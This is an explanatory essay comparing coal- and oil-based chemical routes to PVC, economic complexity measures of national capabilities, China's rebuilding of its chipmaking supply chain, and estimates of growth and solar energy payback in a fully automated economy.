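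German firms also made petrol from coal in two ways. The Bergius process forced hydrogen into coal at several hundred times atmospheric pressure. The Fischer–Tropsch process broke the coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then built hydrocarbons from these gases over a catalyst. During the Second World War, synthetic plants supplied about half of Germany's liquid fuel and over 90 per cent of its aviation petrol. Germany had plenty of coal but little oil and no natural rubber, and the Nazi government supported these industries because a blockade could not cut them off.

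### Why West Germany moved to oil

Raymond Stokes's *Opting for Oil* follows the change from coal to oil in five West German firms between 1945 and 1961. The Allies at first restricted synthetic fuel and rubber, and the country no longer had to prepare for a blockade. Coal, which needed many miners, became expensive, while oil became cheap. New refineries in West Germany also produced naphtha and gases that chemical firms could crack. Among the firms Stokes studies, BASF formed an equal partnership with Shell and Bayer formed one with British Petroleum, while Hoechst went ahead alone.

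West German firms that had led the world in coal chemistry gave up most of it within about twenty years, so lock-in to acetylene was weak there. East Germany inherited the carbide works at Schkopau and kept it running until about 1990. Chemists on both sides of the border had similar training and started with similar plants, but West German firms could buy oil on the world market, while East Germany had its own brown coal and depended on the Soviet Union for oil. Access to oil therefore explains the difference better than attachment to old plants.

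The United States also changed over gradually, according to its submission in *Information on the economic and technical feasibility of mercury-free catalyst* (2025), a document for the Minamata Convention, the international treaty on mercury. American firms began making vinyl chloride for PVC from acetylene in the 1920s and from ethylene on a commercial scale in the 1950s. Ethylene had become the main raw material by the 1980s, and the last mercury catalyst went out of use in 2001.

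### Coal again in South Africa and China

South Africa had cheap coal and no oil when its government founded the company Sasol in 1950. Sasol's first Fischer–Tropsch plant began production in 1955. Two much larger ones followed in the early 1980s, after oil prices rose sharply and Iran, the country's main supplier, stopped selling it oil. The process yields a wide mixture of hydrocarbons, from which Sasol separates ethylene and propylene as well as fuels. A Sasol plant therefore has as many coproducts to handle as a naphtha cracker.

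China also has far more coal than oil. Its newer plants turn coal into a gas, the gas into methanol, and the methanol into ethylene and propylene, both olefins. The first opened at Baotou in 2010 (Kokel, 2026, *China Accelerates Coal-to-Olefins Expansion*). Coal-to-olefins capacity was 19.1 million tonnes a year at the end of 2024, according to *China's coal chemical industry enters new phase of low-carbon transformation*, and *China chemical industry sets global capacity and technology records* puts it above 20 million at the end of 2025. Sezgün and Ersöz (2025), in *Closing the old, adding the new*, give China's total capacity as nearly 60 million tonnes of ethylene and 78 million of propylene, so coal accounts for about 15 per cent of the combined total.

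Coal has a much larger share of Chinese PVC, most of which is still made from carbide. The broker's report *氯碱行业景气度逐步触底，双碳政策、PVC无汞化推进将加快行业景气度底部向上* (Jin, Song and Zhang, 2026) gives 2025 output as 17.4 million tonnes from carbide and 6.6 million from ethylene, which makes the carbide share 73 per cent. In 2018 carbide accounted for about 83 per cent of capacity, according to Shi (2019). One figure is for output and the other for capacity, but the carbide share has probably fallen, since most of the plants that opened in 2025 use ethylene.

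The carbide route protects Chinese producers from oil shocks. Argus' *Chinese carbide PVC could temper US exports to Asia* (2026) reports that American PVC export prices rose by more than 55 per cent in the first month of the war in the Gulf, while prices for Chinese carbide-based PVC rose by 36 per cent. Mysteel's *China May PVC ethylene-calcium carbide cost gap shrinks 26.13%* (2026) reports that carbide PVC still cost 1,812 yuan (about $250) a tonne less to make in China than ethylene PVC in May 2026.

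### Two routes to PVC

The coal route begins by heating coal to make coke and limestone to make lime. A furnace at around 2,000 °C combines them into carbide, water releases the acetylene, and the acetylene reacts with hydrogen chloride over a mercury catalyst:

CaO + 3C → CaC₂ + CO

CaC₂ + 2H₂O → C₂H₂ + Ca(OH)₂

C₂H₂ + HCl → C₂H₃Cl

The last product is vinyl chloride, which another plant links into long chains to make PVC. The hydrogen chloride for the coal route comes from burning hydrogen in chlorine. Salt electrolysis supplies both gases in exactly the right proportions, so the coal route uses up the hydrogen that the oil route leaves over.

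The oil route refines crude oil into naphtha and cracks the naphtha to get ethylene. Three linked reactions then make vinyl chloride:

C₂H₄ + Cl₂ → C₂H₄Cl₂

C₂H₄Cl₂ → C₂H₃Cl + HCl

C₂H₄ + 2HCl + ½O₂ → C₂H₄Cl₂ + H₂O

The intermediate is ethylene dichloride, which forms at 50 to 70 °C in the first reaction and splits at about 500 °C in the second. The third reaction, oxychlorination, uses a copper catalyst and produces about half the ethylene dichloride.

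In the following count, each chemical conversion is one process, and so is the refining of crude oil. The count leaves out purification, transport and equipment manufacturing. Quantities are per tonne of PVC.

| | From coal and limestone | From naphtha |
|---|---|---|
| Mined raw materials | Coal, limestone, salt | Crude oil, salt |
| Processes before vinyl chloride | Coking, lime burning, carbide smelting, acetylene generation, salt electrolysis, hydrogen chloride synthesis | Refining, steam cracking, salt electrolysis, chlorination, oxychlorination |
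| Final processes | Vinyl chloride synthesis, polymerisation | Dichloride splitting, polymerisation |
| Total processes | 8 | 7 |
| Main catalysts | Mercury chloride | Copper chloride, usually iron chloride |
| Carbon source | At least 0.58 tonnes of carbon | About 1.3 tonnes of naphtha |
| Coproducts | Caustic soda, lime sludge, carbon monoxide, coal tar | Caustic soda, hydrogen, propylene, butadiene, pyrolysis gasoline, refinery fuels |
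| Electricity | About 7.1 MWh | About 2.1 MWh, plus a little for the cracker |
| Energy, including raw material | Over 80 GJ | About 57 GJ |

The two routes are similar in variety but differ greatly in volume. The coal route's carbide furnace accounts for most of the difference in electricity use. *Ein Ökoprofil der ZhongTai Chemical Company, Urumqi* (Niu 2010) reports that a tonne of PVC takes about 1.4 tonnes of carbide. Jin and colleagues put the electricity needed for each tonne of carbide at about 3,400 kilowatt-hours, so the furnace uses 4.8 megawatt-hours per tonne of PVC. Both routes also use about 1.5 megawatt-hours for the chlorine, and the remaining stages take about 0.8 on the coal route and 0.55 on the oil route.

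A coal power station that turned 40 per cent of its heat into electricity would burn about 64 GJ of fuel to supply 7.1 megawatt-hours. The carbon in the carbide furnace would release another 19 GJ if burnt. The total of 83 GJ is nearly 50 per cent more than the 57 GJ that Niu gives for European PVC, though the comparison is rough because the total is a sum of separate stages.

Published figures can make the coal route look more efficient than the oil route. Niu's model of a Chinese carbide-based plant puts energy use at only 7.13 GJ per tonne, but it starts with carbide and hydrogen chloride already made. Chinese efficiency standards set a benchmark of 193 kg of coal equivalent per tonne for carbide PVC and 620 kg for ethylene PVC. The coal route looks three times as efficient by these benchmarks, apparently because they too leave out the energy used by the carbide furnace.

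The coal route also leaves about 1.7 tonnes of lime sludge per tonne of PVC. Cement works can use some of it. The naphtha route's coproducts are more valuable, but separating and using them takes more plants.

### The mercury problem

Mercury chloride is the only catalyst on the coal route, and some of the mercury escapes. In its national report to the treaty, *2025 Full Reports of the Minamata Convention on Mercury*, China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment (2025) counts 69 producers that still use mercury and reports that they used about 619 tonnes in 2024. That is roughly 36 grams per tonne of PVC. China has banned new mercury-based plants since 2017 and expects its last mercury mine to close in August 2032.

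The Minamata Convention requires countries to end this use of mercury five years after its members agree that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. They failed to agree in November 2025, so the five-year period has not begun. Under *Decision MC-6/5* (2025), they will reconsider the question at their next meeting.

Three Chinese companies already use gold catalysts on a large scale, in plants that can make a combined 1.1 million tonnes a year. Switzerland told the treaty's secretariat that mercury-free production was already competitive. China disagreed, partly because refitting the whole industry would cost over 10 billion yuan. That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the industry can make about 22 million tonnes a year, which puts the refit at around 450 yuan per tonne of yearly capacity. An annual charge of 10 per cent on that sum would add about 45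 yuan to the cost of a tonne that sold for nearly 4,300 yuan at the end of 2025. Gold and other changes would add more, however, and many producers were already losing money.

A gold catalyst would replace one scarce metal with another and leave the other processes in place, although it needs drier gas and some new equipment. The Chinese firm Dezhou Shihua has combined the two routes. It reacts acetylene with ethylene dichloride over a mercury-free catalyst, and each pair of molecules produces two molecules of vinyl chloride. This eliminates the mercury but makes the plant depend on both carbide and ethylene.

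### How the counting affects the result

A difference of eight to seven means little, because another reasonable choice of boundaries can reverse it. In *Life Cycle Analysis of Calcium Carbide Method Polyvinyl Chloride*, Tao divides the coal route into four main units: carbide smelting, acetylene generation, vinyl chloride synthesis and polymerisation. Divided the same way, the oil route has three units if the reactions that make vinyl chloride count as one, and five if they count separately. Counting purification would add more to the oil route than to the coal route, because a cracker's gases have to go through compressors, refrigeration below −100 °C and a series of distillation columns, while acetylene from carbide mainly needs washing and drying.

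The number of processes an economy would have to add to make PVC also depends on what it already has. An economy with blast furnaces has coke ovens and lime kilns, so it would need six more processes to make PVC from coal and seven to make it from oil. An economy with refineries and crackers but no blast furnaces would need eight for coal and five for oil. China uses both routes, which share only salt electrolysis and polymerisation, so it has 13 processes for making one plastic. Keeping both routes adds far more variety than keeping a second railway gauge does.

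PVC is also a favourable case for coal, because its building block is only one reaction away from acetylene. IG Farben needed eight processes to make butadiene for rubber, counting from coal and limestone, while an oil-based producer needs three: refining, cracking and extraction. The choice of raw material can therefore greatly change the number of processes a particular product needs, and for butadiene the newer industry is simpler.

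China's coal-to-olefins plants differ from oil-based plants mainly in the early steps. Making ethylene and propylene from coal takes about five processes, compared with two from oil: separating oxygen from air, turning the coal into gas, adjusting the gas, making methanol and converting the methanol. The plants that then make polyethylene, polypropylene or ethylene oxide are the same. Because the sector has dozens of such plants, the three extra processes add little to the total number.

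### The same customers

Both sectors made goods for the same buyers, so comparing them cannot show whether those buyers needed so many different chemicals. PVC made with carbide still competes directly with PVC made with ethylene. In June 2026, S&P Global reported that carbide PVC, which was cheaper, was taking market share from ethylene PVC in India. Argus describes carbide PVC as lower in quality and suitable for fewer uses, so the two are not perfect substitutes.

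The oil industry's range of products was partly shaped by earlier work with coal. The German chemist Fritz Klatte patented a way to make vinyl chloride from acetylene in 1912, when his employer was looking for new uses for acetylene. Oil companies later found cheaper ways to make PVC, the plastic produced from vinyl chloride, which customers already knew. The two industries are therefore not independent experiments. Nor were the engineers in either industry trying to keep the number of processes small.

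Changing the product can remove more processes than changing the raw material. Polyethylene can replace PVC in many water pipes, and making it from oil takes three processes (refining, cracking and polymerisation) instead of seven, although an economy might still need salt electrolysis to make caustic soda.

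## Product exports and the accumulation of capabilities

A country needs much more than a list of reactions to make PVC. It needs people who can recognise a failing furnace lining, test the product and repair the compressors, as well as a port, a reliable grid and courts that enforce contracts. Economists call these capabilities, meaning the skills, institutions and know-how that a place needs to make a product and cannot easily import.

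The physicist César Hidalgo and the economist Ricardo Hausmann argue that countries gain capabilities gradually and so tend to move from the products they already make to related ones. If they are right, history affects the order in which a country learns to make things, though it may or may not affect how many things the country has to learn. Trade records are good evidence of the order but poor evidence of the number.

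### Which products go together

*The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations* (Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues, 2007) compared countries' exports of 775 products. It treated a country as an effective exporter of a product if the country's revealed comparative advantage in that product was above 1. Revealed comparative advantage is the product's share of the country's exports divided by its share of world trade. If pumps make up 2 per cent of a country's exports and 1 per cent of world trade, its revealed comparative advantage in pumps is 2.

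Researchers can measure how closely two products are related by how often the same countries export both. Suppose 20 countries are effective exporters of pumps, 25 of motors and 15 of both. A pump exporter then has a 75 per cent chance of exporting motors, and a motor exporter has a 60 per cent chance of exporting pumps. The proximity of the two products is the lower figure, 0.6. Researchers can calculate it without knowing which skills pumps and motors share.

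Most pairs of products have little in common by this measure, since 65 per cent of the proximities are below 0.2. Metal goods, machinery and chemicals form a dense core, while farm products, fish, clothing and minerals lie around the edge.

The researchers then took products that a country barely exported in 1990 and checked which had become effective exports by 1995. For 79 per cent of products, the countries that took up the product already exported more of its neighbours than the countries that did not. If a country's nearest existing export had a proximity of 0.8, its chance of taking up the product within five years was about 15 per cent, compared with almost nil at a proximity of 0.1.

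They also simulated countries spreading repeatedly to every product above a given proximity to their existing exports. With a minimum proximity of 0.55, both Chile and South Korea reached the core. At 0.65, Chile could not spread at all, while Korea slowly added a few products near machinery and electronics. In this simulation, a country's initial exports affected which products it could eventually reach.

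Proximity can also reflect things other than know-how. A country may export both copper and selenium because the same ore contains them, or both coffee and bananas because they grow in similar climates.

### The economic complexity index

*The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) defines a country's diversity as the number of products it exports effectively, and a product's ubiquity as the number of countries that export it effectively. Malaysia and Pakistan each exported 104 products in 2000, but an average of 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. Fewer countries could make what Malaysia made, which suggests that Malaysia had capabilities Pakistan lacked.

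The economic complexity index extends this reasoning by repeated averaging. A country's score is the average score of its products, and a product's score is the average score of the countries that export it. Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Theory of Economic Complexity*, give an example with five countries and six products:

| Country | Products exported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
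| C | All six | 0 |
| D and E | 1, 2, 3 | −1 |

Products 4 to 6 come from A, B and C, so each scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. Products 1 to 3 each score −2/3. Averaging again gives scores of 2/3 for A and B, 0 for C, and −2/3 for D and E. The pattern is the same as before but a third smaller. Repeated averaging eventually makes all the scores equal, and the index is the pattern of differences that fades most slowly. This pattern is the second eigenvector of the matrix that turns one round of country scores into the next.

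Country C exports the most products but has only a middling score, so the index is not a count of products. *Interpreting Economic Complexity* (2017) shows that the index is equivalent to a standard method for dividing a network into two groups of similar members. The arithmetic in the example works equally well with every sign reversed, so researchers need other information to decide which group is the complex one.

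Hidalgo and Hausmann found that countries with higher complexity had higher incomes, and that countries poorer than their complexity suggested tended to grow faster afterwards. Complexity and income in 1985 helped explain growth over the next twenty years, and did so better than standard measures of export concentration. However, they fitted their equation to those same twenty years of growth, which is an easier test than forecasting. Harvard Kennedy School's official growth projections also use income, natural-resource exports and each country's links to more complex products, so their record does not test the complexity index alone.

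### Losing a capability

The theory behind the index treats capabilities like Lego bricks. A country can make a product only if it has every brick the product needs. If a product needs x capabilities and a country has each one independently with probability r, the chance that the country can make the product is rˣ. For a product that needs 20 capabilities, this chance is about 0.12 if r is 0.9 and about one in a million if r is 0.5.

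Hausmann and Hidalgo (2011), in *The Network Structure of Economic Output*, fitted this model to trade data. In the best fits, the world had 65 to 80 capabilities and an average country had 86 to 89 per cent of them. Their figures imply that an average product needs 11 to 21. These capabilities are units in a model, so their number is not an estimate of how many skills industry uses.

In one fit of the model, there are 70 capabilities, and each product has about a one-in-four chance of needing any given capability. An economy with all 70 can make every product. If it loses one, it can still make the roughly 75 per cent of products that do not need it. If it loses five, it can make about 24 per cent (0.75⁵), and if it loses ten, about 6 per cent.

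The same arithmetic makes it hard for a poor country to start accumulating capabilities. Among the roughly 5,100 products in the data, a country with 35 of the 70 capabilities can expect to make none, and a 36th capability adds almost nothing. A country with 60 can make about 290 products, and one more capability adds nearly 100. Hausmann and Hidalgo call this a quiescence trap, because a poor country has little reason to acquire a capability it cannot yet use.

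A designer simplifying an industrial base would not remove capabilities at random. She would choose the products she wanted and keep whatever they needed. For n products, the expected number of capabilities to keep is 70 × (1 − 0.75ⁿ):

| Products wanted | Capabilities needed, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 5 | 53 |
| 10 | 66 |
| 20 | 70 |

By this calculation, an economy that makes 20 products needs almost as many capabilities as one that makes 5,000. The table overstates the difficulty of reducing capabilities because it assumes that each product requires a random set of them. Real products come in clusters, so an economy that gave up clothing and leather could do without seamstresses and tanners. But when products share many skills, cutting the list of products by 90 per cent may remove far fewer than 90 per cent of the capabilities.

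The model cannot show whether a less demanding set of skills could make the same products, because it leaves out substitution. Hausmann and Hidalgo accept that one capability can sometimes replace another, but they group such alternatives into a single capability, so that no substitution between capabilities remains. A carbide furnace and a steam cracker might then both count as the capability to make the building block of PVC. The model estimates the damage from losing that capability, but not how many plants and materials it requires.

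### Capabilities that nobody has observed

In *Measuring the Intangibles*, Cristelli, Gabrielli and colleagues (2013) reject the averaging behind the index. They point out that diversified countries export almost everything, so the fact that Germany exports a product does not show that it is difficult to make. If a poor country exports it too, it is probably simple. They therefore propose a rival index in which a country's "fitness" is the sum of its products' complexities, and a product's complexity depends mostly on its least fit exporter.

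A product's complexity is calculated as 1 divided by the sum of 1/fitness for all its exporters. If two countries export it and each has a fitness of 10, its complexity is 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5. If a country with a fitness of 0.1 also starts exporting it, its complexity falls to about 0.1, whereas the average fitness of its exporters falls only from 10 to 6.7.

Both indices use gross exports, which include the value of imported parts. A country that assembles phones from foreign chips therefore appears to have the capabilities of a chipmaker. Koch (2020), in *Economic Complexity and Growth*, recalculated fitness using only the value each country adds to its exports. In 2014 Japan ranked first on the economic complexity index and China on the original fitness index, but the United States ranked first on Koch's. His method also favours large economies because it weights each country by its share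 of the world total.

Koch compared changes in each index with growth in income per person across 40 countries from 2000 to 2014. Changes in his index accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in growth, against 31 per cent for the economic complexity index and 24 per cent for the original fitness index. The result suggests that imported parts distort the older measures. The comparison doesn't test whether his index can forecast growth, because the changes in complexity and income happened over the same years.

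A more basic difficulty is that researchers infer capabilities from the same exports that capabilities are supposed to explain. Hidalgo and Hausmann partly checked this inference by using American employment data to count the kinds of job each product requires. They found that diversified countries export products requiring more kinds of job. The employment data are useful because they come from outside the trade records, but the check assumes that every country makes a given product with the American mix of jobs.

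The strongest recent evidence against the capability interpretation comes from regional data within countries. Du and Zaccaria (2026), in *Economic complexity at subnational level*, used such data from Brazil, China and Italy to calculate the complexity of the same products. If a product's complexity reflects the capabilities it needs, data from Italian provinces should rank products in roughly the same order as data from countries. The two rankings were uncorrelated. They conclude that the methods should not be used within countries, but they still trust the global rankings, which agree with separate measures based on jobs and on exporters' incomes.

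Perhaps provinces of one country share laws, universities and ports, so their exports differ for other reasons. That would be compatible with the capabilities theory, but it would also mean that export patterns reveal capabilities only where capabilities differ.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski answer the complaint that the economic complexity index has no theoretical basis. They model countries with different capabilities, derive what each country exports, and then derive the index from those exports. In the model, the index rises with a country's stock of capabilities even when chance determines more than half of those capabilities. This proves that the index works under the model's assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe real economies.

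*Across Time and (Product) Space* (2025) estimates a list of capabilities for each country and finds that countries with more capabilities usually score higher on the index. The lists still come from trade data, so they could share errors with the index. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) avoids one kind of circularity by calculating product complexity from 80 per cent of economies and country complexity from the remaining 20 per cent. Neither paper identifies a specific skill and checks whether a country has it.

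### The order of learning and the size of the set

The evidence on related products fits two accounts. In the first, a country's history determines the order in which it acquires capabilities, but every country needs the same capabilities to make a given product. In the second, making a product takes more capabilities than it has to, because everyone has copied techniques that happen to need many skills.

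*The Atlas of Economic Complexity* (Hausmann, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) explains why the order in which countries develop industries would depend on history. People don't train as watchmakers where there is no watch industry, and without watchmakers nobody starts one. Countries get around this by moving into industries that need only a few new skills. But *How the Taxonomy of Products Drives the Economic Development of Countries* (2014) finds that most countries follow recurring paths, which suggests that the order is not entirely a matter of chance and that some steps are hard to skip.

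Trade data cannot show whether a product could be made with fewer skills. If every country made pumps in a needlessly complicated way, pumps would still appear close to the other products that use the same skills. As with steel, a country that could no longer buy the usual machines would provide a better test.

### China's chip supply chain

China has been in roughly that position since 2019, when the United States restricted the electronics company Huawei's access to American technology and equipment. Three years later, Washington extended the controls to China's whole semiconductor industry (Lee 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). South Korea's steelmakers had been able to order a complete steelworks from Japan, but China had to learn to make many of its chipmaking machines itself.

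The hardest machine to replace is the lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market. The older of its advanced machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and sharpen the image with a film of water between the lens and the wafer, a method called immersion. The newest ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

By late 2026 the main links stood as follows:

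| Link | Position in China |
|---|---|
| Processor design and manufacture | Copied, but behind the leaders |
| Ordinary memory chips | Copied, with some foreign machines |
| Etching and deposition machines | Largely copied |
| Immersion DUV scanners | Copied, in small numbers |
| EUV scanners | Missing, partly replaced by repeated DUV exposure |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI processors | Still in development at the main memory maker |

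*China reportedly starts making homegrown DUV chipmaking tools* (Chen, 2026) reported that production of immersion scanners started in July. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (Park, 2026) adds that a state-owned company in Shanghai planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The scanners' speed, precision and share of working chips were still unproven. ASML had been selling immersion scanners for about twenty years by then, so manufacturers can know that a machine is possible long before they are able to build one.

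Another Shanghai company, SMEE, says it buys over 90 per cent of the key components for its chipmaking scanners within China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). That percentage could be misleading, because the scanners do not work without the remaining components. Similarly, *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li, 2026) reports that the memory maker YMTC aims for 70 per cent of its machines to be Chinese, but that its advanced chips still depend on foreign ones.

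China has also used another method to work around its lack of an EUV scanner. The narrowest line a scanner can print is roughly 0.3 times the wavelength of its light divided by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. This is about 43 nanometres for immersion DUV (0.3 × 193/1.35) and about 12 nanometres for the standard EUV machine (0.3 × 13.5/0.33).

A chipmaker with only DUV can print every fourth line, then shift the pattern slightly and print the next set, until four passes have filled the gaps. The lines can then be about 11 nanometres wide. This method requires more exposures and more etching, which create more chances to fail. If each pass spoils 2 per cent of the chips, four passes spoil about 8 per cent.

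This route requires fewer kinds of equipment but more of the equipment that the factory already has. It does not need EUV's special mirrors or its light source, which fires a laser at droplets of molten tin. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, so the method is not a Chinese discovery.

Lee reports that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip made in China when it launched in late 2025, performed about as well as a three-year-old flagship Android phone. Yu (2026) argues in *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does* that China can make better chips without first building its own EUV machine.

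China's experience with chipmaking mostly supports the view that a given product needs a given set of capabilities. Its engineers had strong reasons to look for short cuts, but with great effort they have rebuilt the foreign supply chain piece by piece. They still use lithography, etching and deposition, and they still need very pure silicon and gases. The exception is extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which turned out to be unnecessary for chips a few years behind the best. How many capabilities a product needs therefore depends partly on how good it has to be.

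The test has limits. China was never completely cut off, and it could keep using foreign machines it already owned. Its chips also had to compete with foreign ones and run existing software. Like the steelmakers of Japan and Korea, its engineers were not trying to keep the number of processes small. Killian (2026) suggests in *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* that the new scanners could start a second chip supply chain. A second chain would double the number of suppliers for many machines while adding few new kinds of process.

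### How much one person can know

These supply chains need some of their specialists because people can learn only so much. Hausmann and colleagues use the term "personbyte" for the amount of knowledge one person can hold. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice rather than from a manual. American undergraduate degrees have taken four years for centuries, so universities have coped with the growth of knowledge by adding subjects. The official American list of occupations had 840 entries in 2010.

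A product that needs 100 personbytes needs at least 100 people with different knowledge, in one firm or several. Hidalgo argues that firms have a limit too. According to the CFA Institute's review of his book *Why Information Grows*, he calls this limit a firmbyte, the point at which a firm does better to work with another than to develop everything itself.

If each worker could hold ten personbytes, ten people could make a product that now takes a hundred. The number of pairs who might have to explain things to each other would fall from 4,950 to 45, and some suppliers would no longer have a reason to be separate firms. A population of AI systems might have this advantage if it could acquire the tacit knowledge.

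Human limits explain only part of the division into firms. A large plant makes oxygen more cheaply per tonne than several small ones, so one gas company may supply several steelworks. Customers may also want rival suppliers to keep prices down. Greater mental capacity would not remove the physical steps in production. If ASML absorbed Zeiss, the German company that makes its lenses and mirrors, the chip industry would have one fewer firm but would still have to polish the same mirrors.

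## A minimal solar power system designed for a robot economy

China's chipmakers had human staff and customers, and their chips had to run existing software. In 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, asked what industry could do without such constraints. His series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, first estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow with current methods. Binder then designed a solar power system from scratch that could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. The design includes a bill of materials, so readers can check whether it uses fewer kinds of material as well as less material overall.

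### How fast an automated economy could copy itself

The starting estimate assumes that AI and robots can do all the work of industry, while technology otherwise stays the same. Because factories can make robots, output is limited by how quickly factories and machines can make more factories and machines, and no longer by the number of workers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate, which an economy reaches if it reinvests everything it makes in the right proportions.

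The earlier two-industry example, with steel and machines, can show the calculation once it includes equipment. Suppose the steel industry holds $1.00 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, the machine industry holds $0.50, and a tenth of all machines wear out each year. If the machine industry makes $100 of machines a year, the steel industry has to make $50 of steel. The industries then hold $50 of machines each, and the year's output goes to these uses:

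| Use of the new machines | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inputs to steelmaking | $5 |
| Inputs to machine making | $20 |
| Replacing worn-out machines | $10 |
| Expansion | $65 |

A stock of $100 gains $65 a year, so the growth rate is 0.65 a year. With continuous compounding, the economy doubles in ln 2/0.65, or about 1.07 years. For an economy with many industries, economists write x = Ax + Dx + λBx, where x is the list of yearly outputs and λ is the growth rate. A, D and B give the inputs used, the equipment worn out and the equipment held per unit of yearly output. Von Neumann's rate is the highest λ that any mix of outputs can sustain.

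Binder solved this equation for 398 American industries, using data for 2017. He priced a robot body at $30,000 and assumed that one computer server could replace about 130 workers. The growth rates per year, with each row adding to the one above, were:

| | Plants run as now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 |
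| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The economy doubles in 1.2 to 1.5 years before accounting for consumption. The cost of computing is the weakest input because it depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. In Binder's figures, making robots and chips ten times as expensive lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 18, although he writes that this would not affect growth significantly.

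Some readers doubted that anyone would want so much output. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, and another replied that an arms race has no natural limit. Binder answers that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months, and that competition would push owners to reinvest more. He adds that if machines could do all but one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short, provided displaced workers could do the remaining tasks.

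In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) objects that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give little idea of how likely it is. This fairly describes von Neumann's rate, which is the maximum that production methods allow rather than a forecast. The present economy would also need several years to build up the right industries.

### Methods chosen for human workers

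The ceiling depends on methods that, in Binder's words, "were designed around human workers at human wages". The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes what only those workers need. It cuts offices, shops, staff lunches and payroll systems entirely. Factory buildings and vehicles become 10 per cent cheaper without toilets, locker rooms and drivers' cabs. The largest savings come from office space. With short construction delays, these cuts raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year.

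Binder then adds better management, more labour-intensive methods and equipment that wears out sooner. If an economy doubles every year, it will be about a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out. The machine's later output would hardly matter, so a cheaper one that lasts a few years is a better investment. All these changes together raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. The upper figure is less secure because the AI model Claude supplied the limits on how far each kind of equipment can shrink, and no measurements support them.

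Older techniques could also speed up growth. Since 1947, American manufacturers have saved labour by using more machinery, which slows growth when labour is cheap but machinery is not. Binder found 97 products similar enough to compare across the decades and had a computer choose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this gives a growth rate of 1.69 to 1.84, or a doubling in about five months.

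Removing offices and cabs speeds up growth and takes items off the list. Combining methods from several decades also speeds up growth but probably adds items, since the fastest mix spreads most production over four of the five years and still needs robots and computers made by the methods of 2017. An economy that ran 1947 steelworks beside 1987 machine shops would need more kinds of equipment than one that used a single year's methods.

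An engineer who commented on the third part proposed making everything five times smaller, because most processes run faster at a smaller scale, though ovens and electric motors do not. He estimated that a miniature economy could double in about five weeks. It would need just as many kinds of machines, because even a tiny lathe needs bearings, a motor and cutting tools.

### Energy payback time

A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as its builders used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if nothing else limited its growth, an economy powered by such panels could not grow faster than a tenth per day, a rate at which it would double every 6.9 days.

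Today's large silicon solar plants take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. This becomes a serious constraint on growth if the economy stops burning fossil fuels. Binder calculates that an automated economy without offices or other human overheads could grow at a rate of 1.15 per year with present fuels, but only 0.48 on solar power. Electricity generation would be the slowest part of the economy to reproduce.

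Much of a conventional panel's mass is there to help it survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed every component of the new system to last one year instead, and made each as light as its function allowed. He calculated payback times for a version with enough storage for the night and 1,000 km of transmission lines:

| | With today's processes (days) | At the thermodynamic minimum (days) |
|---|---|---|
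| Panels | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Cables, converters and lines | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Batteries | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Total | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The minimum is the same kind of limit as the one for iron and aluminium, and no real factory would reach it. The figure of about ten days assumes only today's energy use per kilogram of material.

### Panels, batteries and power lines

The panel is a plastic film, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over soil. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with roughly 11 kilograms for a conventional panel. A machine unrolls it over the ground and fixes it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a family of light-absorbing crystals, generate the current. The upper layer absorbs visible light, and the lower one absorbs the near-infrared light that passes through. Each is half a micrometre thick, enough to absorb about 99 per cent of the light it can use.

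A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25 per cent efficiency, and after losing another 20 per cent to dust, heat and wiring, the film delivers 40 watts per square metre. Making a square metre of the film alone takes 4.08 MJ, about half of it for the plastic sheets, and the film generates that much energy in 28 hours. The 25 per cent efficiency is optimistic but plausible. The best laboratory cells of this type have reached 28 per cent, and Binder expects 22 to 25 per cent from complete panels. Manufacturers have not yet made panels of this type on a large scale.

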